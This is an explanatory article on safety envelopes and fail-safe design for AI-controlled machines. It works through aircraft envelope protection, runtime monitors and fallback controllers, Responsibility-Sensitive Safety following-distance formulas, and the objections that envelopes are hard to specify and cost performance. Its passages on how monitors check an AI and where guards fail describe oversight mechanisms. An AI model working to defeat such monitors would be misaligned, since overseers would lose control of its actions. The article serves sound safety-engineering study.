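# Safety envelopes and fail-safe design for AI: the objections that envelopes are hard to define and too restrictive

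## What are a safety envelope and a fail-safe design?

A safety envelope is a set of limits on the states a system may be in, or the actions it may take, within which its designers consider it safe. A fail-safe design is one in which a failure leads to a state that causes little or no harm. Both ideas are older than artificial intelligence. Aircraft engineers draw envelopes of speed and load, and railway engineers built signals that drop to "stop" when a cable breaks. Engineers now apply both ideas to machines controlled by AI, largely because nobody can check a trained neural network line by line like a short program, but engineers can set limits around the network without understanding its inner workings. Critics object that such limits are hard to define correctly and that they reduce the performance people wanted from the AI.

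### Safety envelopes

The best-known envelope is an aircraft's flight envelope. The textbook chapter *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts* explains that aerodynamics and airframe strength limit every manoeuvre. Engineers plot these limits on a diagram of airspeed against load factor. The load factor is lift divided by weight, so it is 1 in level flight and rises in a tight turn or a sharp pull-up. The Federal Aviation Administration's (2002) airworthiness rule on the manoeuvring envelope requires an aeroplane to meet the strength requirements at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the boundary.

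Modern fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, also enforce an envelope in flight. The computers calculate the limits and add a margin. On an Airbus A320, they ignore the part of a command that would take the aircraft past those limits, whereas pilots of a Boeing 777 can override the limits by using extra force on the controls. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 pulled out of a near-vertical dive at an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, and damaged the tail but saved the aircraft. Envelope protection without an override would have blocked that pull. Airbus replied that its system would have prevented the dive.

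A safety envelope can be defined without describing the whole machine. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in the assurance of critical computer systems, give the example of a nuclear plant, where the protection envelope consists of limits on pressure, temperature, flux and flows. The envelope uses these few outside measurements instead of a detailed picture of the core.

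Designers can also start from the states outside the boundary. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in defining a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. Designers list these states and turn each into a constraint on how they build or run the system. Because the definition takes the worst-case conditions as given, the list is limited to what designers can influence. For example, a car maker cannot stop a lorry from pulling out, but can keep the car from travelling too fast to stop when one does.

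Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give the idea a compact mathematical form, using an automatic emergency brake as their example. Let S be the set of states of the car and its surroundings that the designers know to be safe, and let EB be the effect of the braking manoeuvre. The safety requirement is then

EB(S) ⊆ S

In words, braking from any state in S leads to another state in S. The set can include situations that the brake can still control but the driver can't. Once S is known, engineers can try to verify that the system is safe. But Rueß and Burton begin by "assuming we can identify" such a set, and much of the argument about envelopes concerns that assumption.

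### Fail-safe design

A mechanical railway signal shows "clear" when a cable holds its arm up and "stop" when the arm is horizontal. If the cable breaks, gravity brings the arm down and trains halt. Electronic signalling works on the same principle. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes systems that set signals to "stop" when they detect any of several failure conditions. The stopped train is the *safe state*, the condition a fail-safe system moves to when something goes wrong. The drawback of this design is that it delays passengers.

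A fail-safe design limits the harm a failure causes, whether or not it makes failures rarer. The chapter *Safety*, from a textbook on machine learning in production, illustrates the difference with Leveson's example of a pressure tank. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure prevents the explosion even if the walls are thin. Dobbe applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that because we should expect models to fail, the features that take effect when they do deserve the closest scrutiny.

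Different machines have different safe states. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares a robot vacuum cleaner with a driverless car, both of which use AI to recognise their surroundings. The vacuum cleaner can just switch off, but a moving car may have to slow down gradually and send out warning signals, because shutting down at speed is dangerous. An aircraft in flight or a heart pacemaker has no safe way to stop, so it must keep working after a failure. Engineers call such systems *fail-operational* and usually build them with duplicate parts, such as several engines with separate fuel supplies.

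Fail-safe design is one of several established ways to make a system safe. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) took four of these from the engineering literature and looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning. They wrote before large language models and mainly had classifiers and similar predictors in mind.

- Inherently safe design removes the hazard altogether, as when an airship builder leaves out the hydrogen. For machine learning they suggested models that people can interpret, and the exclusion of inputs with no causal link to the outcome.
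- Safety reserves leave room between normal use and breakage. A safety factor is the largest load that a structure can bear divided by the load for which its designers built it, and a safety margin is the difference between those loads. The counterpart is to train a model *h* so as to keep the worst case of R(*h*, θ) / R\*(θ) small. Here θ stands for the unknown conditions of use, R(*h*, θ) for the model's expected loss under them, and R\*(θ) for the loss of the best model one could have chosen had one known θ.
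- Safe failure covers fuses, boiler valves and the dead man's switch on a train. Its counterpart is the "reject option", in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low and a person decides.
- Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh added careful design of the user's experience and open data.

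They saw two weaknesses in the reject option. Models usually measure confidence by distance from the boundary between two classes, but that distance means little in regions with no training examples, so a model can be confident there without good reason. Human review also takes time, and they thought only something like a dead man's switch would work for decisions made within milliseconds. The list has no separate entry for envelopes, which perhaps draw most on safety reserves, since engineers set an envelope's edge some way short of the point where harm begins.

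### Four states and three strategies

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use a four-state model to show where such measures act. A system is *OK*, in *error*, in *safe failure*, or in *unsafe failure*. In this field, a fault is a cause, such as a design mistake or a broken part, and an error is a wrong value or configuration inside the system. A failure occurs when the system's outward behaviour departs from what people specified or expected.

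The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss for other reasons, illustrates the terms fault, error and failure. An Uber test car used a poor method to combine data from its cameras, radar and lidar (the fault). For more than five seconds its software classified a woman walking a bicycle as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, and never determined her path (the error). The car hit her (the unsafe failure). The system was in error for several seconds before it failed, and a safety mechanism has to act in that interval.

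Three strategies go with the model. *Fault avoidance* uses rigorous design and checking to keep the system from ever passing from OK to error. Airliner makers must rely on it because testing alone cannot establish the reliability they need. Their target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years, and more than a century even with a thousand copies running at once. Aircraft makers make up for the limits of testing with a thorough understanding of how their systems work. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such an understanding is not yet possible for machine learning, and that fault avoidance therefore cannot be the main strategy there.

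*Fault tolerance* means expecting errors and returning the system from error to OK before anything fails. *Failure management* covers the cases where that does not work. The aim is to make the failure safe and then recover, as when a defective train halts and the operator takes it out of service. Recovery is possible even from an unsafe failure, as when a railway revises its signalling after a crash, but the loss may be heavy. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a recovery strategy does not directly suit systems whose failure would be irreversible or threaten society as a whole.

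### How the two fit together

A safety envelope sets the limits within which a system may operate, while a fail-safe design determines what happens when something breaks. A system can have either without the other. When its cable snaps, the railway signal falls to "stop" whether or not the train has a speed limit, and a speed limit alone would not make the signal do so.

Many systems use both, though, and the four states show why. Fault tolerance works only if something can recognise an error, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that designers need well-defined safety requirements for this. An envelope is one way to state them. The *monitor* (Bloomfield and Rushby also call it a guard) checks at run time whether the system or its AI is within the limits. A simpler and well-assured *fallback controller* takes over when the monitor triggers it. In a version that Winther and Fredriksen describe,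 the monitor selects either the AI or the older control logic in each cycle of the control loop to run the next cycle. Engineers call such an arrangement runtime assurance.

Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is an unmanned aircraft, flown by an AI, that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace, a "geofence". A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI if the aircraft leaves the geofence. The geofence is the envelope and the override is the fail-safe part. Neither the navigation system nor the guidance system uses machine learning, so the case for safety does not depend on the AI.

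Recent work on AI sometimes combines the two ideas and sometimes treats them as alternatives. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) combines them in one model claim: a system is safe while it operates within a validated envelope, and on leaving it moves to a safe state by halting, degrading its service or handing over to a person. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) lists them as separate options, one a non-AI backup that may do nothing, the other a supervisor that restricts the AI to a safe set of actions. Its own AI has no such backup because it only informs the plant's operators, and an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic provides the safety. The two approaches therefore differ in emphasis, and designers seldom have to choose strictly between them. Fail-safe design is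 also still unfinished. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) observes that current work on the interaction of people and AI relies on safe defaults and fail-safe modes, and leaves open how to build systems that degrade gracefully.

### The following car and the two objections

An AI-driven car following another car illustrates both objections. Its safety envelope is a minimum gap that lets it stop in time if the front car brakes abruptly. The gap depends on the two speeds, how quickly the rear car reacts and how hard each car can brake. The rule comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017 and that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye used in their test fleet. The AI may drive in any way that keeps this gap. A fail-safe design instead determines what the car does after a failure, such as the loss of its forward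 sensors.

The *definitional objection* is that a correct envelope is impossible, or at least very difficult, to write down. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) holds that a provable envelope is possible only where the system's dynamics are fully known. Otherwise one can still set a rough limit, like the circuit breakers that cap price movements on financial markets, but with a much weaker guarantee. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) accepts the physics behind the following car's envelope but objects that on a real road nobody knows the exact values to put into the equations. The doubt goes further in the debate over Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals for proving that an AI meets a formal safety specification. A critic quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write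 a specification that rules out an AI exploiting human psychology.

The *over-constraint objection* is that an envelope forbids safe and useful behaviour and so limits what the AI can do. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor discards any output that breaks its rules, even one that is better than anything a conventional controller would produce. Koopman and colleagues use *permissiveness* to mean how freely a system can operate within its safety limits. A following gap long enough for an icy hill is far too long for a flat, dry road, and they doubt that people would want a car that always kept it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that designing hazards out from the start very often limits the usefulness of an autonomous system too much. Protective functions that respond to the situation are less restrictive, but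 it is harder to show that they are safe. Making an envelope less restrictive can therefore make it harder to define. For example, a car that shortens its gap on dry roads needs a reliable way to tell that the road is dry.

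## Why is a safety envelope hard to define?

A safety envelope is hard to define because it requires several tasks, each difficult for its own reasons. Engineers have to express the harm they fear in measurable quantities, describe how the system moves, and choose numbers for that description. They also have to determine the system's state at run time and make sure that it can continue safely from every state they permit. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the 2017 rule set behind the minimum following gap, illustrates these difficulties well because its rules are mathematical and other researchers have since checked them.

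### Turning a harm into variables

No rule for a single car can exclude all collisions, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and a rule against ever being surrounded would, in practice, stop it from driving. They therefore chose a narrower harm to rule out, a collision that the car itself causes. They based the meaning of "cause" on the legal duty of care, which requires people to act with reasonable care when they could hurt others. They expressed this duty as five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, and then looked for a mathematical form for each.

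That choice is a disputable judgement about law and custom. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that assigning blame by the RSS rules may fault a driver whose departure from the prescribed response helped other road users. Traffic law can also be vague, as in the German requirement that a following distance be "large enough". *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system that uses a language model to choose a car's manoeuvres, replaces those words with a threshold calculated from the two vehicles' speeds and the reaction time, so that a program can check it. The system avoids relying on traffic rules in the model's prompt because the model might interpret them ambiguously.

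Machine learning adds to the difficulty because engineers often use it for jobs they cannot program by hand, and usually nobody can specify those jobs exactly either. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note that a maximum error rate can serve as the specification for an object detector. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, engineers have to translate the safety requirement into reward signals, which is much less straightforward. Some critics go further and argue that nobody can ever specify harm completely, a claim that matters most for general-purpose AI.

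Sometimes engineers know what the harm is but cannot measure it in time. Some limits are extrinsic, meaning that engineers can check them from outside the AI. For example, a drone stalls if it flies too slowly, so a separate device can monitor its airspeed and intervene before it stalls. But when an AI recommends doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the harm from a wrong dose appears too late for an outside check to prevent it. A cap on the dose would stop gross errors, but a dose below the cap can still be wrong for a particular patient. The limit therefore has to be intrinsic, meaning that designers build it into the way the AI reaches its recommendation. An envelope then loses much of its appeal, because engineers wanted one so that they would not have to vouch for the AI's inner workings.

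### Modelling how the cars move

RSS begins with a single lane on which no car reverses. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. Let v be the rear car's speed and u the front car's speed. Let ρ be the rear car's response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, and b the least braking it will apply afterwards. Let B be the hardest braking the front car can manage. The minimum safe distance is then

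d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)}

The terms follow from school physics:

- vρ is the distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it responds.
- ½aρ² is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates during that time.
- (v + aρ)² / (2b) is its braking distance. By the end of the response time its speed has risen to v + aρ. Stopping then takes (v + aρ)/b seconds, and its average speed while stopping is half of v + aρ.
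- u² / (2B) is the front car's braking distance, worked out in the same way. The formula subtracts it because the front car moves forward by that amount before it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at 0.3 g in that time and then brakes at 0.6 g, while the front car brakes at 1 g. The rear car could travel 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 = 72.4 metres before it stops, and the front car travels 31.9 metres, so the rear car must stay at least 72.4 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres behind.

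This calculation compares only where the two vehicles stop, so Koopman and colleagues found that it can miss a collision midway through braking. For example, a car with excellent brakes may be following a lorry with poor ones. When the lorry begins to slow, the car gets closer during its response time, then brakes harder and drops back. Their calculated positions may overlap during braking, which would mean a collision, even though the car's final position is behind the lorry.

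Their correction is to calculate how much the gap has shrunk at the moment when the two speeds are equal, because after that the rear car falls back. Let w = v − u + (a + B)ρ, the speed at which the rear car is closing in at the end of its response time. If w is positive and the rear car brakes better than the front car (b greater than B), the gap shrinks by

(v − u)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² + w² / (2(b − B))

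The first two terms are the distance lost during the response time, and the third is the distance lost from then until the speeds match. The rear car must keep either this distance or the original d, whichever is larger. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, but the front one can brake at only 0.3 g while the rear one can brake at 1 g, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero and the corrected one gives 1.4 metres. The difference grows when the rear car is faster. If the rear car travels at 30 metres per second and the front one at 20, with the same braking limits as before, the original formula still gives zero, while the corrected one gives about 18 metres.

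The original proof is valid, but it depends on an assumption that is missing from the statement of the result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed in the proof that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, which means the gap is always smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the same proof in four cases and calls the assumption "crucial". A developer who used only the formula and entered a low value of B, because the vehicle in front was a heavy lorry, would get a wrong answer and no warning.

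The RSS formula is exact within its assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in a logic for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, and showed that a collision becomes possible if the starting gap is even slightly smaller than the RSS distance. A shorter gap is therefore safe only under different assumptions.

Even a correct proof is about a model, and the software in a car may behave differently. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) measured how often this happens in the component that steers a car along a planned path in Autoware, an open-source self-driving platform. The component was too complicated to prove anything about directly, so Ishii used a simpler model in which the controller may choose any steering and acceleration within certain bounds. Ishii used a proof assistant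 to show that the modelled car stays in a narrow corridor and can reach its next target point at the right speed, then ran 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators to check whether the software kept to the model's assumptions.

With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the software met every assumption and reached its target in 83.9% of the recorded stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one. Every stretch that met the assumptions reached its target, but the proof did not apply to the rest. When Ishii tightened the position tolerance to 5 centimetres, the share that met the assumptions in the detailed simulator fell to 43.7%.

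The proofs have become easier. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) presents a tool that generates the proof tasks for guards of this kind. Of the 32 tasks in its case studies, 27 needed trivial human help or none, and an experienced user could finish each of the others in under an hour. Writing the formal model still takes specialist skill.

### Choosing the numbers

The RSS formula is easy to apply to different vehicles because only the numbers change. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) even applies it to air taxis entering a flight corridor. The numbers are much harder to settle. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats thresholds taken from RSS as one option for the safety-envelope metrics in J3237, a technical document on automated driving.

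Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that the rear car cannot determine how hard the car in front can brake. If its designers set B too low, the front car may brake harder than they assumed, and the guarantee no longer holds. If they set B very high, the rear car drives extremely defensively. With an infinite B, it treats every vehicle ahead as already stationary, and the distance in the example above rises from 40.5 to 72.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

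Koopman and colleagues listed what a car would have to know to get the numbers right:

- The front car may have better brakes or tyres than the factory fitted, and even the strength of its driver's leg affects how hard it brakes. Most vehicles cannot brake at more than 1 g, but some on public roads probably can.
- The rear car's own brakes may be worn, overheated or wet from a puddle, and its tyres may be cold or have little tread left.
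- Friction depends on both the tyre and the road surface. On a downhill slope the tyres press less firmly on the road while gravity pulls the car forward, and in a bend the tyres use part of their grip for turning.
- Conditions vary over very short distances. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.
- Some events break the assumptions outright. A boulder can stop the front car faster than any brake, a spilled load can make the road slippery, and on an icy hill the front car can slide backwards.

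Sensors can only approximate many of these values, and some they cannot measure at all before the car brakes. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into small classes with separate limits, rather than using the worst value for everything. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenes for testing, also finds the RSS distances longer than a near miss requires, because they allow for a slow reaction and weak braking. This is consistent with the proof that the distance is minimal, because the formula gives the shortest gap that covers the worst case and most encounters are less severe.

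RSS proves safety only under assumptions that a real road will sometimes break, but every safety argument has assumptions, and RSS states them where others can examine them. Because its formula and conditions were explicit, Koopman and colleagues could find the missing collisions, and Ishii could count how often the software met the model's conditions. Hasuo adds that written rules help to settle who is liable after a crash, since investigators can ask which driver broke them. The main alternative is to rely on test mileage. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a car would have to drive some 30 billion miles to support a claim of one fatality in a billion hours, and start again after each change to its planning software.

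The reply is good, but a stated assumption still needs evidence. Koopman and colleagues warn that designers who call a value the "worst case" when it is only very likely to hold hide the uncertainty without removing it.

### Perceiving the state

To apply the following-distance rule, a car must detect the vehicle ahead and estimate its distance and speed. Bloomfield and Rushby divide a machine's model of the world into two parts. The *domain model* describes how things behave, such as how quickly cars can brake. People can write it by hand and check it, as they did for RSS. The *local model* describes the machine's current surroundings. In a self-driving car, neural networks build it from camera, radar and lidar data. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody yet has an adequate way to show that such a model is accurate.

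A guard that uses the same local model as the AI inherits that model's errors, a criticism Bloomfield and Rushby make of RSS. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the guard misses her too and will approve a path that hits her. The guard can also fail when the system does detect the pedestrian. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected her but never worked out her path, so a distance rule would have had no reliable speed or direction to use.

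Researchers have put much effort into making perception robust, so that a small change in the image does not change the result. Without robustness, a few small stickers on a traffic sign can make a classifier misread it. But methods that guarantee robustness have worked only for networks much simpler than a self-driving car's object detector. Bloomfield and Rushby add that robustness is the wrong target, because a guard needs accuracy and a robust network can still be consistently wrong.

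Designers can avoid the problem when a guard needs no learned perception, as with the geofenced aircraft. For a car, the closest equivalent is a simple obstacle detector connected to the brakes, which covers only some of the dangers. One official American classification lists 37 categories of accident, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against side-on collisions at junctions.

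*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) proposes a middle course. A guard around an unmodified driving network converts the RSS stopping distance into a limit on throttle and brake. The guard uses a sensor that detects obstacles without classifying them, so it doesn't need to distinguish a bicycle from a van. The sensor also picks up harmless roadside clutter, so the guard ignores anything outside the car's intended path. This prevents needless braking but could delay the response to someone about to step off the kerb.

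Bloomfield and Rushby describe a choice between two kinds of guard. Engineers can vouch for a guard that doesn't use machine learning, but it intervenes crudely, perhaps too crudely for passengers to accept. A guard with learned perception can act earlier and more gently, but engineers can't vouch for it in the same way.

### What must be known before a machine can be enveloped

The philosopher Scott Robbins would deal with the perception problem by changing the machine's surroundings. In robotics, a robot's envelope is the space it can reach, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the word to environments that people build to suit a machine's limited abilities. His example is the dishwasher, which succeeds because it works inside a closed box, whereas a humanoid robot would struggle at the sink. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, makes envelopment a condition for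 using AI. People may use a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow, provided they have enveloped it, which requires knowing its training data, inputs, function, outputs and the boundaries within which it works.

An AI that classifies moles meets the condition. It labels pictures of moles "malignant" or "not malignant", and doctors can measure how often it is right without knowing how it decides. They can use what they know about the training data to set limits on its use. If most of the pictures came from fair-skinned patients, they should not rely on the AI for darker skin. The possible inputs matter less when no output can do harm. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, could receive video from every street camera in the world and would still only produce a legal move.

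A driverless car can receive unlimited inputs, and its outputs can kill. Robbins argues that a country would have to keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off its roads and fit road signs with transmitters to envelop the car. In his view, developers of such machines either know too little about the machine to build an envelope, or know what envelope it needs but find it too expensive or impractical. He considers it unethical to deploy the machine in both cases, and puts driverless cars in the second.

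Robbins discusses the objection that a car contains many separate algorithms, and that some, such as one that counts passengers, are easy to envelop. He answers that the car's users experience its turns and braking, so the whole car must be enveloped. He also grants that envelopment would stifle some innovation, and that an enveloped machine may still be bad at its job or have a job that no machine should do.

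Robbins's condition is probably too strict. RSS reduces one car following another to one gap, two speeds and four fixed numbers, so it does not need a list of everything a car might meet. But the car still has to measure the gap and the speeds in an open world, and Robbins and the critics of learned perception agree on that. Robbins's remedy also works where people are willing to pay for it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something similar for a driverless shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated AI perception if it ran on an isolated track.

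### A safe way onward from every permitted state

A car one metre behind another at motorway speed has not hit anything, but it may already be unable to avoid a collision. An envelope that excluded only collisions would permit this state. Engineers must therefore also exclude every state from which the system can no longer stay safe, which requires them to predict what could happen next.

RSS handles this by pairing each distance with a *proper response*. When the gap falls below d, the rear car must not accelerate by more than a during the response time ρ. After that it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped it must not start while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. Suppose the gap is safe now. If it later becomes too small, at that moment it is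 still just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, because they defined d that way. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument applies again.

Rueß and Burton wrote this property as EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from a safe state leads to a safe state. Hasuo explains that it is useful because it reduces a question about the future to one that the car can check now. A guard only has to compare the present gap with d.

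The proof depends on the exact wording of the rules. In traffic, a car calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a small, sensible-looking change that would require a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. The car could then have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front at the same time. Limits that are reasonable individually can therefore leave no permitted action when combined.

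A safety envelope also depends on other road users. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) guarantees that no collision occurs if all vehicles comply with the RSS rules. The proof can therefore leave out most of the difficult modelling, including the vehicles' internal workings, but it has to assume that pedestrians follow rules too. Hasuo likewise excludes freak events, such as a comet hitting the car in front.

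Koopman and colleagues give an example in which two cars lose any safe way forward although neither is driven badly. The cars descend into a steep valley with ice on the lower part of the road. The rear car starts down on dry tarmac, leaving a large gap, but reaches the ice halfway down and slides. The front car has already slid through the bottom and up the far side, and is now sliding back. They collide in the valley despite the large initial gap. RSS has a separate rule for vehicles moving towards each other, but that rule also assumes that both can brake.

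The distance a car needs to stay safe can depend on which computer plans its route. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) consider a car that sends part of its route planning to a nearby server by radio. This saves energy and computing power on board but lengthens the response time ρ, and so the distance the car needs. Their system first calculates the RSS distance with the slower, remote response time. If the gap is too small, it calculates again with the local response time plus the time needed to switch back. If the gap passes this second test, the car enters a state they call "guarded", between safe and dangerous. The server continues to plan while the car's own planner starts running at a reduced rate, ready to take over. If the gap fails both tests, the car switches to its own planner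 and brakes. Dehler and colleagues tested the method in simulation and in a real car, and acknowledge that it reduces the time the car can use the server.

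## How much performance does a safety envelope cost?

The performance lost to a safety envelope can range from nothing to nearly everything people wanted from the machine. The loss depends mainly on how precisely engineers know the danger, but also on what the machine is compared with. Automated cars are usually compared with human drivers, who often break the rules that an automated car would have to follow.

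### Permissiveness and false interventions

Engineers can measure *permissiveness*, which is how much freedom a system has within its safety limits. For a car following another, a rule is more permissive if it requires a shorter gap. For an AI that picks one action at a time, engineers can calculate the share of its choices that the monitor allows.

A *false intervention* is a takeover or stop when no harm was coming. How often it happens depends on the AI as well as on the limits, so a bold AI with loose limits may trigger more false interventions than a cautious AI with tight ones.

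Winther and Fredriksen treat unnecessary interventions as a reliability problem, which is easier to manage than a safety problem because it requires less rigorous evidence. In their example, a car uses AI for cruise control and simple rules with radar or lidar for collision avoidance. If the AI behaves oddly, collision avoidance intervenes more often, which makes the car less dependable but no more dangerous. This reasoning suits a chemical plant better than a motorway, where a car that brakes hard unnecessarily endangers the vehicles behind it.

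### Can an AI be cleverer than its monitor?

Winther and Fredriksen see a dilemma in requiring an AI itself to be safe, because the constraints needed to show that it is safe also reduce its value. They consider three ways to gain enough confidence in the AI. Engineers could use only techniques they know how to assure, but this would rule out much of machine learning. They could impose rules during training, but the rules would have to be conservative and would limit how well the AI learns. Or they could check its outputs at run time. This leaves the AI the most freedom, but "the smartness of the AI is limited by the monitor" because the monitor discards any output that breaks its rules.

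The argument is right about individual outputs but easy to overstate. A program can check whether Go moves are legal without any skill at the game, and it does not hold back an AI that beats every human player. A monitor limits an AI's actions, but the AI can be far cleverer than the monitor within those limits. The limits reduce performance when the best action looks like a bad one, as with the 5.5 g pull that saved the China Airlines 747.

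Engineers can reduce this performance loss by having the monitor track the state of the system instead of the AI's outputs. Many systems change slowly enough for the monitor to measure an action's effect before it has to intervene. The AI can then try actions that no conventional controller would have chosen, and the monitor takes control away from it only at the last possible moment. In a process that changes quickly, that moment may come too soon for the monitor to switch control in time.

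### Following distance and road capacity

We can measure how much an envelope restricts a following car by calculating the minimum gap the car must keep. Koopman and colleagues did this at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with the same response time and acceleration as in the 40.5-metre example. They sorted each car's braking ability into ranges and calculated the worst case for each combination of ranges. The minimum gap ran from 1.4 to 727.2 metres.

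If v is the speed in metres per second, d the gap and L the length of a car, the number of cars that can pass along one lane in an hour is

q = 3600v / (d + L)

because 3600v metres of traffic pass a fixed point in an hour and each car takes up d + L of them. With cars 5 metres long, a selection of the gaps gives these capacities:

| Front car brakes at no more than | Rear car brakes at no less than | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
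|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 1 g | 1.4 m | 14,060 |
| 1 g | 1 g | 16.7 m | 4,150 |
| 1 g | 0.6 g | 40.5 m | 1,980 |
| no limit | 0.6 g | 72.4 m | 1,160 |
| 1 g | 0.3 g | 100.1 m | 860 |
| 1 g | 0.1 g | 338.2 m | 260 |
| no limit | 0.05 g | 727.2 m | 120 |

The first row is only of theoretical interest, because few passengers would accept a gap of 1.4 metres at that speed. The last row describes a car that may be on ice and is following one that could stop instantly.

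The benchmark in *Vehicle automation and freeway ‘pipeline’ capacity in the context of legal standards* (Le Vine, Kong and colleagues, 2017) is 2,400 cars an hour at about 85 km/h, the most that human drivers achieve on a motorway lane according to a standard American manual. Compared with this benchmark, the 40.5-metre gap reduces the lane's capacity by a little under a fifth, and the 72.4-metre gap reduces it by about half. In the icy worst case, a twentieth of the capacity remains.

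Official advice to human drivers is stricter than the 40.5-metre RSS rule, which is a gap of about 1.6 seconds at 25 metres per second. New York recommends two seconds, and Florida and Texas recommend four. At the same speed, those gaps are 50 and 100 metres, which would allow about 1,640 and 860 cars an hour.

### What traffic studies found

In simulations, RSS in its original form makes cars stay farther behind the car in front, but engineers can recover some of the lost efficiency. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) built RSS into an adaptive cruise control and simulated sudden braking by the car in front at various following distances. They compared the original condition for triggering the RSS response with one that took the vehicle's intentions into account. The new condition was about as safe in most of the risky scenarios and let the car follow more efficiently.

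Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested two standard car-following controllers with RSS added. They used 6,146 episodes of one car following another, including 223 near-crashes, taken from recordings of real driving in Shanghai. They replaced the maximum acceleration in the RSS formula with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and added a small gap for standing still. The modified cars drove faster on average, accelerated more comfortably and kept closer to the car in front, but the change at first made their acceleration less stable, and the controllers needed adjusting.

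Setting the acceleration to zero in the formula shortens the gap in the 40.5-metre example to 33.7 metres and raises the capacity from 1,980 to about 2,330 cars an hour. A car can measure its own acceleration, so this part of the margin covered an uncertainty that engineers could have removed.

RSS also made at least 80% of the human drivers' near-crashes less severe. In most of them, the modified rule raised the average shortest time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other. These episodes involve pairs of cars, so they are weak evidence of how traffic would flow on a motorway full of cars using RSS.

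Long gaps could also slow the automated car if other drivers cut into them and it had to keep dropping back. Le Vine and colleagues found this unlikely at low speeds. On a congested motorway in California, drivers who changed lanes moved into spaces that averaged 33 to 46 metres. In almost all the study's scenarios at similar speeds, a car that leaves just enough room to stop would keep a gap of less than 15 metres.

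Traffic can also get worse when automated cars reach the limits of the conditions they can handle. *Traffic capacity constraints from level 3 control transitions* (2025) simulated a two-lane highway with Level 3 cars, which drive themselves only in certain conditions and otherwise hand control back to a person. The handovers reduced the road's capacity.

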